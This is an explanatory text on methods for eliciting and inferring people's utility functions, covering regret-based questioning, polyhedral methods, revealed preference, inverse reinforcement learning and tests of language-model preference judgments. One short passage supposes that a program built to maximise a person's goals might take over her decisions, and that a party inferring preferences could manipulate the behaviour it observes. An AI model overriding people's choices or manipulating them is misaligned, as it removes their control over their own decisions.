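In the 2000s, Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed an approach that needs no probabilities. The regret of an option is how much worse it is than the best alternative. The analyst works out each option's largest possible regret under the remaining utility functions and recommends the option with the smallest such value.

In the example, the sure outcome could be worse than the gamble by 0.25 (if its utility is 0.2), while the gamble could be worse than the sure outcome by only 0.15 (if the sure outcome's utility is 0.6). The analyst therefore recommends the gamble for now. The next question can be about an outcome that affects the comparison between the recommended option and the alternative that could beat it by the most. If the respondent prefers a 40% lottery to the sure outcome, the gamble is better under every remaining function and its largest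 regret is zero. If they prefer the sure outcome, the analyst recommends that instead, and its largest regret is 0.05.

This gives a natural stopping rule. The analyst can stop and recommend option a when, for every remaining utility function u and every alternative b,

**EU(b) − EU(a) ≤ ε**

where both expected utilities use u and ε is the largest loss the client would accept. With ε at 0.05, one question is enough in the example, whichever answer the respondent gives. A loss of 0.05 is equivalent to giving up a 5% chance of the best outcome and getting the worst instead, so a client can judge whether it is worth another question.

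Minimax regret gives an unlikely utility function as much influence as a likely one, so it can lead to more questions than the Bayesian approach. The rule also has to change if answers can be wrong, because then no answer completely rules out a function. The analyst can use the expected loss instead, as Chajewska and her colleagues did.

Some methods stop when the set of remaining utility functions is small enough, regardless of the decision to be made. This wastes questions if there is only one decision to make, but it makes sense for an investment service that will use the same function for years.

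### Cutting away possible weights

Marketing researchers led by Olivier Toubia developed a geometric method for products with several attributes. It assumes the additive form, so the analyst only has to find the weights. For three attributes with positive weights that add up to 1, the possible weights form a triangle. If someone prefers a job with the best pay and the worst holiday to one with the worst pay and the best holiday, when both have the same commute, then pay has more weight than holiday, which rules out half the triangle. If they also prefer a job with the best pay but the worst holiday and commute to one with the worst pay but the best holiday and commute, then pay's weight is above 0.5, which rules out half of what is left.

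With more attributes, the triangle becomes a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape in more dimensions. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, describe how Toubia's method chooses each question:

1. Find a central point of the remaining polyhedron.
2. Fit an ellipsoid around the polyhedron and find its longest axis, which shows roughly where the weights are most uncertain.
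3. Take the two sets of weights where this axis meets the polyhedron's surface.
4. Design one product to suit each set, so that a person with the central weights would like both about equally.
5. Ask which product the person prefers, and cut away the weights that disagree with the answer.

Wei and colleagues also mention variants that handle wrong answers, either by allowing a limited number of them or by using probabilities instead of cuts.

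### Recent methods

Toubia's method works well in practice, but nobody has proved that it always narrows the weights down to a single point. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which leaves a long, thin set of possible weights. The coordinate-wise polyhedral method of Wei and colleagues prevents this by choosing the cuts first. It encloses the remaining weights in the smallest possible ball, makes a set of cuts at right angles through the ball's centre, and designs a question to match each cut. For N attributes, a round takes N − 1 questions and shrinks the ball's radius to at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)) of its previous size. With four attributes, ten rounds (30 questions) leave at most 13% of the original radius. With 11 attributes, halving the radius could take 140 questions.

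Wei and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated customers who each answered 30 questions about wireless headphones without error. After about ten questions, every remaining set of weights was right about whether the customer wanted more or less of each attribute. The new method generally did better than Toubia's. But the simulated customers all had similar preferences, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would do with customers whose preferences vary more. The cuts also fix only the difference between the two products in a question, so the analyst still has to find a realistic pair with that difference that a person can easily compare.

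The method can also measure a utility curve for money by joining a few points with straight lines, but this adds another source of error. Suppose a person's true utilities for £100, £300 and £500 are 0.19, 0.51 and 0.75. They prefer a sure £300 to a lottery with a 45% chance of £100 and a 55% chance of £500, which has an expected utility of 0.498. If the analyst has points only at £100 and £500, the straight line between them gives £300 a utility of 0.47. The person's correct answer then implies that £500 is worth less than £100. Wei and colleagues avoid this by asking only about sums where the curve has a point, and adding points as the interview goes on.

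Chen and colleagues designed the maximum utility split method for such curves. Its main version assumes that the person is risk averse and that utility never rises faster than some limit. The analyst finds the sum of money whose utility is most uncertain and asks a question that halves the range of values that utility could take. Suppose the scale runs from £0 to £1,000 and the curve can be at most ten times as steep as a straight line between the two ends. The utility of £100 could then be anything from 0.1 to 1, so the analyst asks whether the person would prefer a sure £100 or a 55% chance of £1,000. Choosing the £100 would remove half the area between the highest and lowest possible curves. An older method picks the sum at random. If it picked £700, whose utility must be between 0.7 and 1, the alternative would be an 85% chance of £1,000, and choosing the £700 would remove only a sixth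 of the area.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with a simulated investor whose automated adviser asked one question every four weeks. After 11 answers, the returns on the recommended portfolios were closer to those the investor's true utility function would have produced than the returns from three rival methods were after 44. The investor was risk averse, as the method assumes, and never made a mistake. The method provably converges on the true curve, but with the limit above, the proof guarantees an error below 0.1 only after about 4,400 questions. And since the method always asks about the most uncertain sum, it can ask about sums that don't affect the decision.

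*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* extends the polyhedral approach to people who follow prospect theory. The analyst must learn both how a person values outcomes and how they weight probabilities, which is difficult because an answer often depends on the product of the two. For example, someone who prefers a sure y to a chance p of winning x reveals that v(y) ≥ w(p)·v(x), where all three quantities are unknown. If x is the best outcome, with its value set at 1, the condition becomes v(y) ≥ w(p), which is a straight cut. The method uses four types of question designed to produce straight cuts. Its tests used simulated answers, and the original polyhedral method it builds on requires error-free answers.

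*The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making* (García-Zamora, Labella and Figueira, 2025) has a person compare m options in pairs, with the winner of each pair going on to the next round. Each comparison eliminates one option, so finding the winner takes m − 1 comparisons. Ten options take nine, while comparing every pair would take 45. The person also places blank cards between the two options in each pair to show how much better the winner is. The size of the gap is the number of cards plus one.

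García-Zamora and colleagues illustrate this with a colleague's opinions of four films. She put *Back to the Future* two units above *The Matrix*, *The Batman* one unit above *Rocky*, and *Back to the Future* four units above *The Batman*. *Rocky* is therefore five units below *Back to the Future*, and the films score 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, from best to worst. These scores are a value function, since she didn't compare any gambles. The method treats her answers as exact, and García-Zamora and colleagues haven't reported a controlled test on people.

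### What a minimal set of questions gives up

The tournament tree method's scores are always consistent, which its developers present as an advantage. But the colleague's three comparisons could not have conflicted, because they form no loop. The same is true of the minimum of 14 comparisons for Sempere's 15 works. The method infers that the colleague likes *The Matrix* two units more than *The Batman*, although she never compared them. If she would have put *The Batman* first, no one could tell from her answers.

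The inferred gap also combines the errors in two comparisons. If each answer is typically off by one unit, the gap between *The Matrix* and *The Batman* is typically off by about 1.4 units, and the order has roughly an 8% chance of being wrong. Asking her to compare the two films directly would help check this. The online version of the method lets people rearrange the final ranking, which helps if they look at it critically.

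Methods that cut the remaining set in two have the same weakness. The analyst only asks questions where either answer would be consistent with the earlier ones, so the answers can never conflict. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would produce as narrow a range as a careful respondent. The width of the range therefore depends on how many questions the analyst has asked and can't show whether the answers were right.

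If 10% of answers are wrong, there is a 65% chance of at least one mistake in ten questions. An analyst who can ask only ten should probably use one or two of them to repeat early questions in a different form, because an early mistake can rule out the largest part of the range. The final range will be wider, but the analyst will have some chance of noticing if it is in the wrong place.

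## Inferring utilities from behaviour or from a language model

An analyst could infer a person's utilities from their behaviour instead of interviewing them. Someone who will answer only 20 questions makes thousands of decisions a year about what to buy, how to travel and which risks to insure against. These decisions have real consequences, and shops and banks already record many of them. But people's actions depend on what they want, what they believe and how well they choose, and the analyst sees only the actions.

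### Revealed preference

The economist Paul Samuelson set out this approach, known as revealed preference, in papers of 1938 and 1948. If Maya buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, the analyst concludes that she likes the first basket at least as much. Suppose she has £10 a week for fruit:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
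|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | £10 | £8 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | £10 | £8 |

Each week, Maya could have bought the other week's basket and had £2 left for more fruit. If she prefers more fruit to less, no single utility function fits both purchases. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a record contains no contradictory loops like this one, some utility function fits all of it. Economists measure how serious a contradiction is by how much they would have to shrink the budgets to remove it. Here the reduction is 20%, because with £8 a week Maya could only just have afforded the other basket, so she might have been indifferent between the two.

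The test assumes that Maya wanted the same things in both weeks and chose the best basket she could afford. If she was baking a pear tart in the first week, her choices don't contradict each other. If her flatmate did the shopping in the second week, the record mixes two people's preferences, which is a case of hidden context.

Purchases like these also reveal only an order of preference. To infer a utility function for gambles, the analyst needs to observe risky decisions, which also depend on how likely the person thinks each outcome is. Suppose Maya pays £30 to insure a £500 phone against theft. If she thinks the chance of theft is 4%, her expected loss is £20, so paying £30 suggests that she is risk averse. If she thinks it is 10%, her expected loss is £50, and she would buy the insurance even if her utility for money were a straight line. The trade-off method deals with unknown beliefs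 by asking matched questions, but a shop's records rarely contain matched pairs of gambles.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a computer program a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the program looks for the series of actions that earns the highest total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour the best choice. For example, a driver who always takes a longer route to avoid the motorway probably gives motorway driving a low reward. An analyst can use this to suggest routes in a city the driver has never visited, where there are no old routes to copy.

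A reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, so it always fits. Early methods avoided this by looking for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Many later methods assume that people choose well but imperfectly. They extend the Bradley–Terry model to any number of actions, with s as the noise scale:

P(action) is proportional to e^(value of the action / s)

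*Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (2021) points out that revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning both treat the observed decision as the best one and look for the utility function within a class the analyst picked in advance. Allowing for random error relaxes the assumption of perfect choice, but the analyst still assumes that people are more likely to choose better actions.

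### One behaviour, several goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn about a person's preferences without assuming anything about the person's rationality. They described a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

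Suppose Maya always buys an apple from the office vending machine in the morning and crisps in the afternoon. At least three descriptions fit:

| Description | Reward for her usual snack at that time | Reward for the other snack | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the snack with the higher reward |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes the snack with the lower reward |
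| No goal | 0 | 0 | Buys an apple in the morning and crisps in the afternoon, whatever the rewards |

All three predict the same purchases, so watching her for longer can't show which is right. But they lead to different advice. A colleague who wants to bring Maya the snack she values more in the afternoon should bring crisps if she is a maximiser, an apple if she is a minimiser, and either one if she has no goal.

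Most people would probably suggest a fourth description, in which Maya always values apples more but gives in to crisps when she is tired. This also fits her behaviour perfectly. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces the observed actions. Without further assumptions, an adviser also can't limit the damage from guessing wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that for any course of action, some possible reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

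### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.

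Suppose a program that predicts everything Maya does needs at least 1,000 lines. Each of the three descriptions in the table needs those 1,000 lines and a few more, such as an instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever the program predicts. All three are therefore almost as simple as any description of her behaviour could be.

They argue that a reasonable description of a person is longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is in every situation. For example, it would have to include how much an irrelevant number changes what Maya will pay for wine, and how much it changes what she will pay for chocolate. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so her behaviour alone doesn't determine these details. This part of the argument is a conjecture. If "values health but gives in when tired" were the most compact way to predict what Maya does, the reasonable description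 would be among the simplest too.

We still couldn't use simplicity to determine whether Maya wants something or its opposite. Starting from the reasonable description, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, which makes the program only slightly longer. The argument requires a sensible programming language, since someone could design one in which the reasonable description takes a single character. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

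### What extra assumptions do

If we assume that people usually choose what they value more, we can rule out the minimiser and the person with no goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, because it concerns what counts as choosing well and cannot be established by observing behaviour. People routinely make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them, which is why the minimiser seems absurd.

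Different reasonable assumptions can lead to different conclusions. If Maya always chooses well, crisps are best for her in the afternoon, but if she chooses well only when she is rested, an apple is best. More data will give a more precise answer under either assumption but won't show which assumption is right. The analyst could ask Maya whether she regrets the crisps and treat her answer as evidence of what she values, but treating it that way is also a normative assumption, and it requires interviewing her as well as observing her choices. The next section covers Armstrong's later proposal for building on people's judgements about their own preferences.

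Knowing how a person reached a decision can also help us infer what they want. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks, based on the cards, that Bob is unlikely to have that pair. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he does have it. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is high or when it is low. With a human brain, we would first have to know which activity represents that estimate.

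Inferring utilities from behaviour is riskier when whoever infers them can also influence the behaviour. If a manipulative advert makes Maya buy more crisps, a company that takes her purchases at face value will conclude that she wanted them. Even with a correct reward function, there is a danger that if Maya pursues her goals imperfectly, a program built to maximise them would do better by taking over her decisions. The paper's model can't represent the value of deciding for oneself.

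### Modelling people's mistakes

Suppose Maya takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 40% but leaves it at home when the chance is 60%. Let c be the cost to her of carrying it and w the cost of getting wet. If both choices were optimal, then

0.4w ≥ c and c ≥ 0.6w

Unless she enjoys getting wet, both choices are optimal only if w and c are zero, which means that neither carrying an umbrella nor getting wet matters to her.

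Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, warn that methods that require perfect consistency may find only a trivial utility function. They treat inconsistent actions as random deviations from a true utility function and propose two algorithms for finding it. One uses the whole record of actions at once, and the other updates its estimate as new actions arrive, which suits people whose preferences change. They report that the estimates approached the true function even with very few observations. Such a test requires knowing the true function in advance. It shows that the algorithms work if deviations are random, but it doesn't establish that people's deviations are random.

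Because many deviations follow a pattern, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting into the model of the person. Under hyperbolic discounting, an outcome loses value quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. For example, the analyst might divide the outcome's utility by 1 plus the number of minutes until it arrives.

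Suppose a salad has a utility of 1 for Maya and a pastry 0.4. The salad bar is five minutes from her office, and a bakery is two minutes away in the other direction. From her desk, the salad is worth 1/6, or about 0.17, and the pastry 0.4/3, or about 0.13, so she sets off for the salad. After three minutes, she passes another branch of the bakery. The pastry is now worth 0.4, while the salad, still two minutes away, is worth 1/3, or about 0.33, so she buys the pastry.

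If this happens every day, an analyst who allows only for random error will conclude that she prefers pastries, which doesn't explain why she didn't go to the nearer bakery. Hyperbolic discounting explains both her route and her purchase. So does a preference for pastries if she doesn't know about the nearer bakery, so the model also has to include her beliefs. The analyst could tell her about that bakery and see whether her route changes.

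### Choice under cognitive limits

Other researchers start from what people can perceive and calculate. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adapts a theory by Andrew Howes and colleagues. The theory assumes that people have only a rough impression of each option's utility and also compare the options feature by feature, sometimes wrongly. They then choose the option that seems best given all this evidence.

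This can explain why adding a worse version of an option makes people more likely to choose the original. Suppose someone is choosing between a trip to Paris and a trip to London, both with free coffee, and a third option is the London trip without coffee. London with coffee is clearly better than London without. A person who is unsure how good the trips are may take this as evidence that London with coffee is a good option, and so raise their estimate of its utility even though their preferences haven't changed.

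De Peuter and colleagues tested the theory on four sets of human choices. They scored each model by how probable it made the choices people had actually made. The table gives the percentage improvement over the Bradley–Terry model:

| What people chose between | Weights that shift with the options on offer | Cognitive limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Voting districts, judged for compactness | 3.7% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
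| Cars | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Rental properties | 2.9% | 3.1% | 4.4% |

The combined model did best or equal best on three of the four data sets, but the older model with shifting weights did better on cars. The model of cognitive limits helped most on the hotel and property data, which other researchers had designed to produce context effects like the one with the free coffee, so it might help less with ordinary choices.

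A better score also can't show that the model's utilities match what people value. If we reversed every utility and had the model choose the option that seemed worst, it would predict the same choices with the same probabilities and get the same score. The data can't distinguish between these two models, so we still have to assume that people try to choose well.

### Separating habits from deliberate choices

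Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, look to neuroscience for a way to separate preferences from mistakes. Some choices are habits reinforced by past rewards, while others come from thinking about consequences. Under their proposal, when a person's choices conflict, an analyst could treat the deliberate ones as evidence of what the person values and the habitual ones as deviations.

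Experiments on animals show that behaviour does not always reflect what an animal wants. In 1982 Christopher Adams reported an experiment in which he trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made the sugar unpleasant by pairing it with illness. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. An analyst who looked only at the second group's lever presses would have concluded that those rats still wanted the sugar.

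The same test is harder to apply to people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that extra training had failed to produce habits in people in five experiments. A person's everyday choices probably mix habit and deliberation, so an analyst can't simply classify each choice as one or the other. Deliberate choices also probably don't always deserve more trust, as the experiment with the posters suggests. Neuroscience might show which process produced a choice, but deciding whether to trust that process requires another normative assumption.

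### Asking a language model instead

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a vast amount of writing to produce text. Some recent systems give a language model a person's description of what they want, ask it for numbers on the person's behalf, and fit a utility function to those numbers. This takes the person almost no time, and the model can answer thousands of questions.

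Ford, Bahk and colleagues at Cornell and Georgia Tech tested whether one utility function could produce such replies (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026). They asked the model price questions, about the most the user would pay for an item, and comparison questions, about how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. They assume that the utility of an offer is the item's value in dollars minus its price, so the answers to the two kinds of question should agree.

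For example, suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $420 for flight A and up to $300 for flight B. If A costs $360 and B costs $220, the user gains $60 from A and $80 from B. When the model compares the flights directly, it should therefore estimate that B could cost $20 more and still be as good as A. If it estimates $50 instead, the two answers differ by $30, or about 10% of the average price. If it estimates that B would have to cost $10 less to be as good as A, the direct comparison favours A, while the separate estimates favour B.

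The researchers also checked whether comparisons add up, meaning that the amount for going from A to B equals the amount from A to C plus the amount from C to B. They wrote nine descriptions of preferences, three each for flights, flats and hotels, and asked each of six models 300 questions. They asked each question 15 times and averaged the replies to reduce random variation.

For each description, the researchers then gave every item whatever value best fitted all the replies. The table shows the typical error that remained, as a percentage of the average price, and how often the two kinds of question disagreed by more than chance would explain:

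| Model | Flights | Flats | Hotels | Price and comparison answers disagreed | They favoured different offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% | 10.4% |
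| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% | 2.1% |

Five models failed the overall test for all nine descriptions, and Qwen failed it for four. Qwen had the largest errors for flights and hotels, so its better result doesn't mean that its answers were more coherent. Its replies to the same question may have varied more, which would make a real disagreement harder to detect.

The comparisons also failed to add up in between 6% and 69% of the checks, depending on the model. In a smaller test on four routes from one offer to another, every model had larger errors when the route was split into 16 steps than when it was split into two. With 16 steps, the average gap was between 10.5% and 36.2% of the price.

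### How much the inconsistencies matter

The errors for flights and flats are small enough that a fitted function might still be useful, especially if one offer is clearly better than the rest. The hotel errors are much larger, but the comparison isn't fair. The hotel questions covered only three rooms, so the researchers had three values to adjust to fit 23 average replies. For flights, they had 19 values to fit 38 replies, which makes a close fit easier. The hotel offers also included a half-star room at $1,000 a night, a price few people would ever have to consider.

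The test is also stricter than asking whether any utility function fits, because subtracting the price from the item's value assumes that a dollar matters equally whatever the person has already spent. Someone on a tight budget could reasonably violate that assumption when choosing a flat, so it may explain some of the failures. This explanation is less convincing for flights that cost a few hundred dollars.

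People also contradict themselves, as preference reversals show. Ford and colleagues had no human participants, so they couldn't tell whether the models were less consistent than the people the models would stand in for. They suggest asking both the same questions.

Consistent numbers could still be wrong. One of the descriptions came from an imagined traveller who was willing to pay "somewhat more" for a shorter flight. That could mean $20 an hour or $100. A model that always used $20 would pass every consistency test but give bad advice to someone who meant $100. The description doesn't give the number, so the model has to guess it from what people generally want.

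### Comparing models with the people they stand in for

Two studies have compared models' predictions with individual people's own answers. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with each of 1,052 Americans and had it predict their answers to a social survey. The model's predictions matched 69% of their answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers 81% of the time, so the model did about 85% as well as they did. By that same ratio, models given only a person's basic demographic details scored 71%, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from patterns in how people with similar demographics tend to answer.

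Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported weaker results in 2025. They built "digital twins" of people from their answers to a large set of earlier questions, then compared the twins' answers with those of the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 measures, the correlation averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did, so an analyst relying on them would tend to miss unusual preferences. Detailed information about each person helped to predict how people differed, but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers.

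The results differ partly because the studies tested different tasks. An answer to a survey question with a few options is easier to match than a response to a new experiment, and guessing a popular answer is often correct. Neither study was designed to measure utility functions. To test a model for that purpose, researchers could have it predict a person's answers to standard gambles or trade-off questions, have the person answer the same questions, and count how often the two sets of utilities lead to different recommendations.

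Until such tests exist, it seems safer to use a model's answers to plan an interview than to replace one. Ford and colleagues mention a system for rental flats in which a language model interviews the user and turns the conversation into starting probabilities for the weights, which the user's own comparisons then update. An analyst could also derive starting probabilities from past purchases, and use the few available questions on the points that matter most to the decision. If the person's first answers are far from those predicted from the model or the purchases, the analyst should widen the starting range for the weights before asking more.

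## Testing the function and handling judgements that still conflict

A utility function can fit every answer the analyst collected and still be wrong, whether it comes from an interview, a shopping record or a language model. Five checks help to catch this. The best time to start checking is during the interview, while the analyst can still explain a question again.

### Five checks

Some choices are wrong whatever a person's utilities are. If Maya picks a 50% chance of £1,000 over a 60% chance, no function that rises with money can fit her answers. The 60% chance *dominates* the 50% chance, meaning that for any sum, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more. She has probably misread the question or stopped paying attention, so the analyst should explain the question again and recheck her answers to the questions around it.

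Dominance can be hard to see, though. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used this pair of lotteries, in which one random draw settles both:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and lottery 2 only 38%. When Graham Loomes and colleagues tried a version with smaller prizes in 1992, 42% of 90 people chose lottery 2. They may have wanted to avoid the regret of choosing lottery 1 and getting nothing in the last column, where lottery 2 pays the top prize. So choosing a dominated option suggests confusion when the question is simple, but may be due to the layout when the question is complicated.

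The analyst should also look for circular preferences and repeat the questions that produced them, to see whether each circle is stable, like that of the tenant choosing between three flats, or just noise.

Repeating questions shows how noisy the answers are. People make the same choice again only about 75–85% of the time, so some mismatches are normal. A few repeats don't reveal much, because someone who normally repeats 80% of their choices has a 12% chance of matching six or fewer out of ten, while someone who answers by tossing a coin has a 17% chance of matching seven or more. The direction of the changes is more informative. If some are towards caution and others towards risk, the analyst needs more answers. If nearly all are towards caution, the person has learned something or is in a different state, and averaging the two sets of answers would hide the change.

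A second method can expose a bias that repeating the first can't, since people may give the same biased answer each time. If the utilities from Maya's probability equivalents are always higher than those from her certainty equivalents, the methods are probably causing the difference. If the gaps have no pattern, noise is more likely. Agreement between the two methods is reassuring only if they have different weaknesses.

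For the fourth check, the analyst leaves some choices out of the fitting and tries to predict them. Even a perfect function wouldn't predict them all. If a person gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked a question twice, and is equally error-prone on every question, about 11% of their choices are errors, so the best possible score is about 89%. If a function fits old choices well but predicts new ones badly, it was probably fitted to noise or based on the wrong theory of choice. The function should also predict better than a simple rule, such as always choosing the option with the higher average payout. In 2012 Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur fitted prospect theory to people's choices and used it to predict their choices a week later. Each person's own parameters predicted better than standard ones, which is some evidence that individual functions capture something stable.

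Finally, the analyst should check whether plausible errors would change the recommendation. Maya's two job offers earlier scored 0.615 for job B and 0.600 for job A. These scores depended on her saying that a 60% chance of the best job was as good as £50,000 with 20 days of holiday. If she had said 62%, job A would have come out ahead. Nobody can name a probability that precisely, so the function doesn't favour either job. Little is at stake, though, because even if her true answer had been 65%, job B would have been only about 0.03 worse than job A on a scale from the worst job to the best. She could reasonably compare the two offers directly and stop there.

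### Four ways to respond to a conflict

Suppose the checks leave a conflict that matters. Maya's three utilities for £400 were 0.5, 0.6 and about 0.49, and she now has to choose between a sure £400 and a 52% chance of £1,000.

| Response | Utility of £400 | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the answers for known biases | 0.35 to 0.49 | Take the gamble |
| Average them | 0.53 | Take the £400, just |
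| Return them to Maya | Whatever she settles on | Depends on her answer |
| Report a range | 0.49 to 0.60 | Either |

The prospect theory correction assumes that she has typical biases, which suits a survey better than a single client.

Averaging works when the errors are random and independent, but not when the answers share a bias or come from different states, such as hunger and fullness. More elaborate repairs have the same limits. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* represents preferences as arrows between options, then repairs them by either changing as few arrows as possible or using the Hodge decomposition, the least-squares method described earlier. It found no satisfactory way to represent inconsistent preferences between lotteries. In a summary of the work, niplav (2023) judges repair methods by seven criteria and reports that two of them are incompatible,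 so no method can meet all seven.

If there is time, it is usually best to ask Maya about the conflict. She may realise that she named 60% because she had started to think of the £400 as hers. If she doesn't know which answer is right, the analyst should report the range.

### Do people want to be consistent?

Savage himself gave the usual answers to Allais's two problems, which violate independence. He later changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If most people did the same, asking them to reconsider their conflicting answers would usually produce answers that fit a utility function.

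Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this on 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They used coloured circles to represent lotteries and explained six rules, including dominance, transitivity, independence and always making the same choice between the same two lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a later choice for them or to choose for themselves, and this could affect their pay. About 85% chose the rule. Only about 10% chose a rule that prescribed the opposite, such as getting C instead of A after preferring A to B and B to C, so participants weren't just agreeing to everything.

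They then broke the rules anyway. People who had wanted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, a difference that could be chance. The researchers showed them each conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. These are the results for four of the rules and for all six together (a few people responded in other ways):

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
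|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

When people resolved a conflict, they mostly sided with the rule. But they sided with independence, the axiom that expected utility most depends on, only about a third of the time. The result for dominance is odd because it was the most popular rule. Perhaps people couldn't see why their choices broke it. They may also have been tired. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to review, people left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. In an online follow-up, people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit the rules, so some of them may have been deferring to the rules without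 being convinced by them.

Herweg and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with 237 participants in Bonn. They left out the absurd rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look better. They also specified what each lottery would pay for every possible draw, so that participants could see reasons to break a rule, such as avoiding regret. Participants reviewed all their choices, whether or not these conflicted. On average, 61% of participants wanted a given rule at the start. Support ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for the rule that Allais's problems test. Under that rule, replacing an outcome two lotteries share shouldn't change which one a person prefers.

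In about a quarter of the cases, people broke a rule in a way that Herweg and colleagues could clearly interpret. In 70% of these, the person kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it, and in the other 30%, the person corrected their choices and ended up accepting it. Dominance was the only rule with about as many mistakes as deliberate violations.

The studies disagree partly because they count different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only violations by people who had wanted the rule, while Herweg and colleagues included those who never did. However, someone who turned down a rule, broke it and then clicked through the review without thinking would count as breaking it on purpose. Herweg and colleagues also set aside people who kept both the rule and the choices that broke it, and such cases made up over a third of the conflicts in Ohio.

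Earlier evidence is mixed too. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky showed 29 people arguments for and against independence, and many still violated it. In recent experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, people also often stood by their choices after reading an argument against them. But Benjamin and colleagues found in 2021 that people who saw the same gamble presented in two ways tended to revise their choices in line with the axiom. An analyst can probably expect clients to correct circular preferences and careless mismatches, but not violations of independence. If a client understands the axiom and still rejects it, more questions won't produce a utility function that represents all the client's preferences.

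### Is there an error-free preference to recover?

In one version of the mug experiment, students who already owned a mug valued it at $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, so the difference seems irrational, but it is unclear which value is mistaken.

Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would prefer if they didn't make errors. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* made the approach famous, call a decision bad if people wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and perfect self-control. Using a formula to correct a probability equivalent for loss aversion is an example of preference purification.

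Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. It attributes all the psychology, such as loss aversion and wandering attention, to the shell. It assumes that the agent inside is rational and has consistent preferences of its own, but nobody has explained how that agent thinks or shown that it exists.

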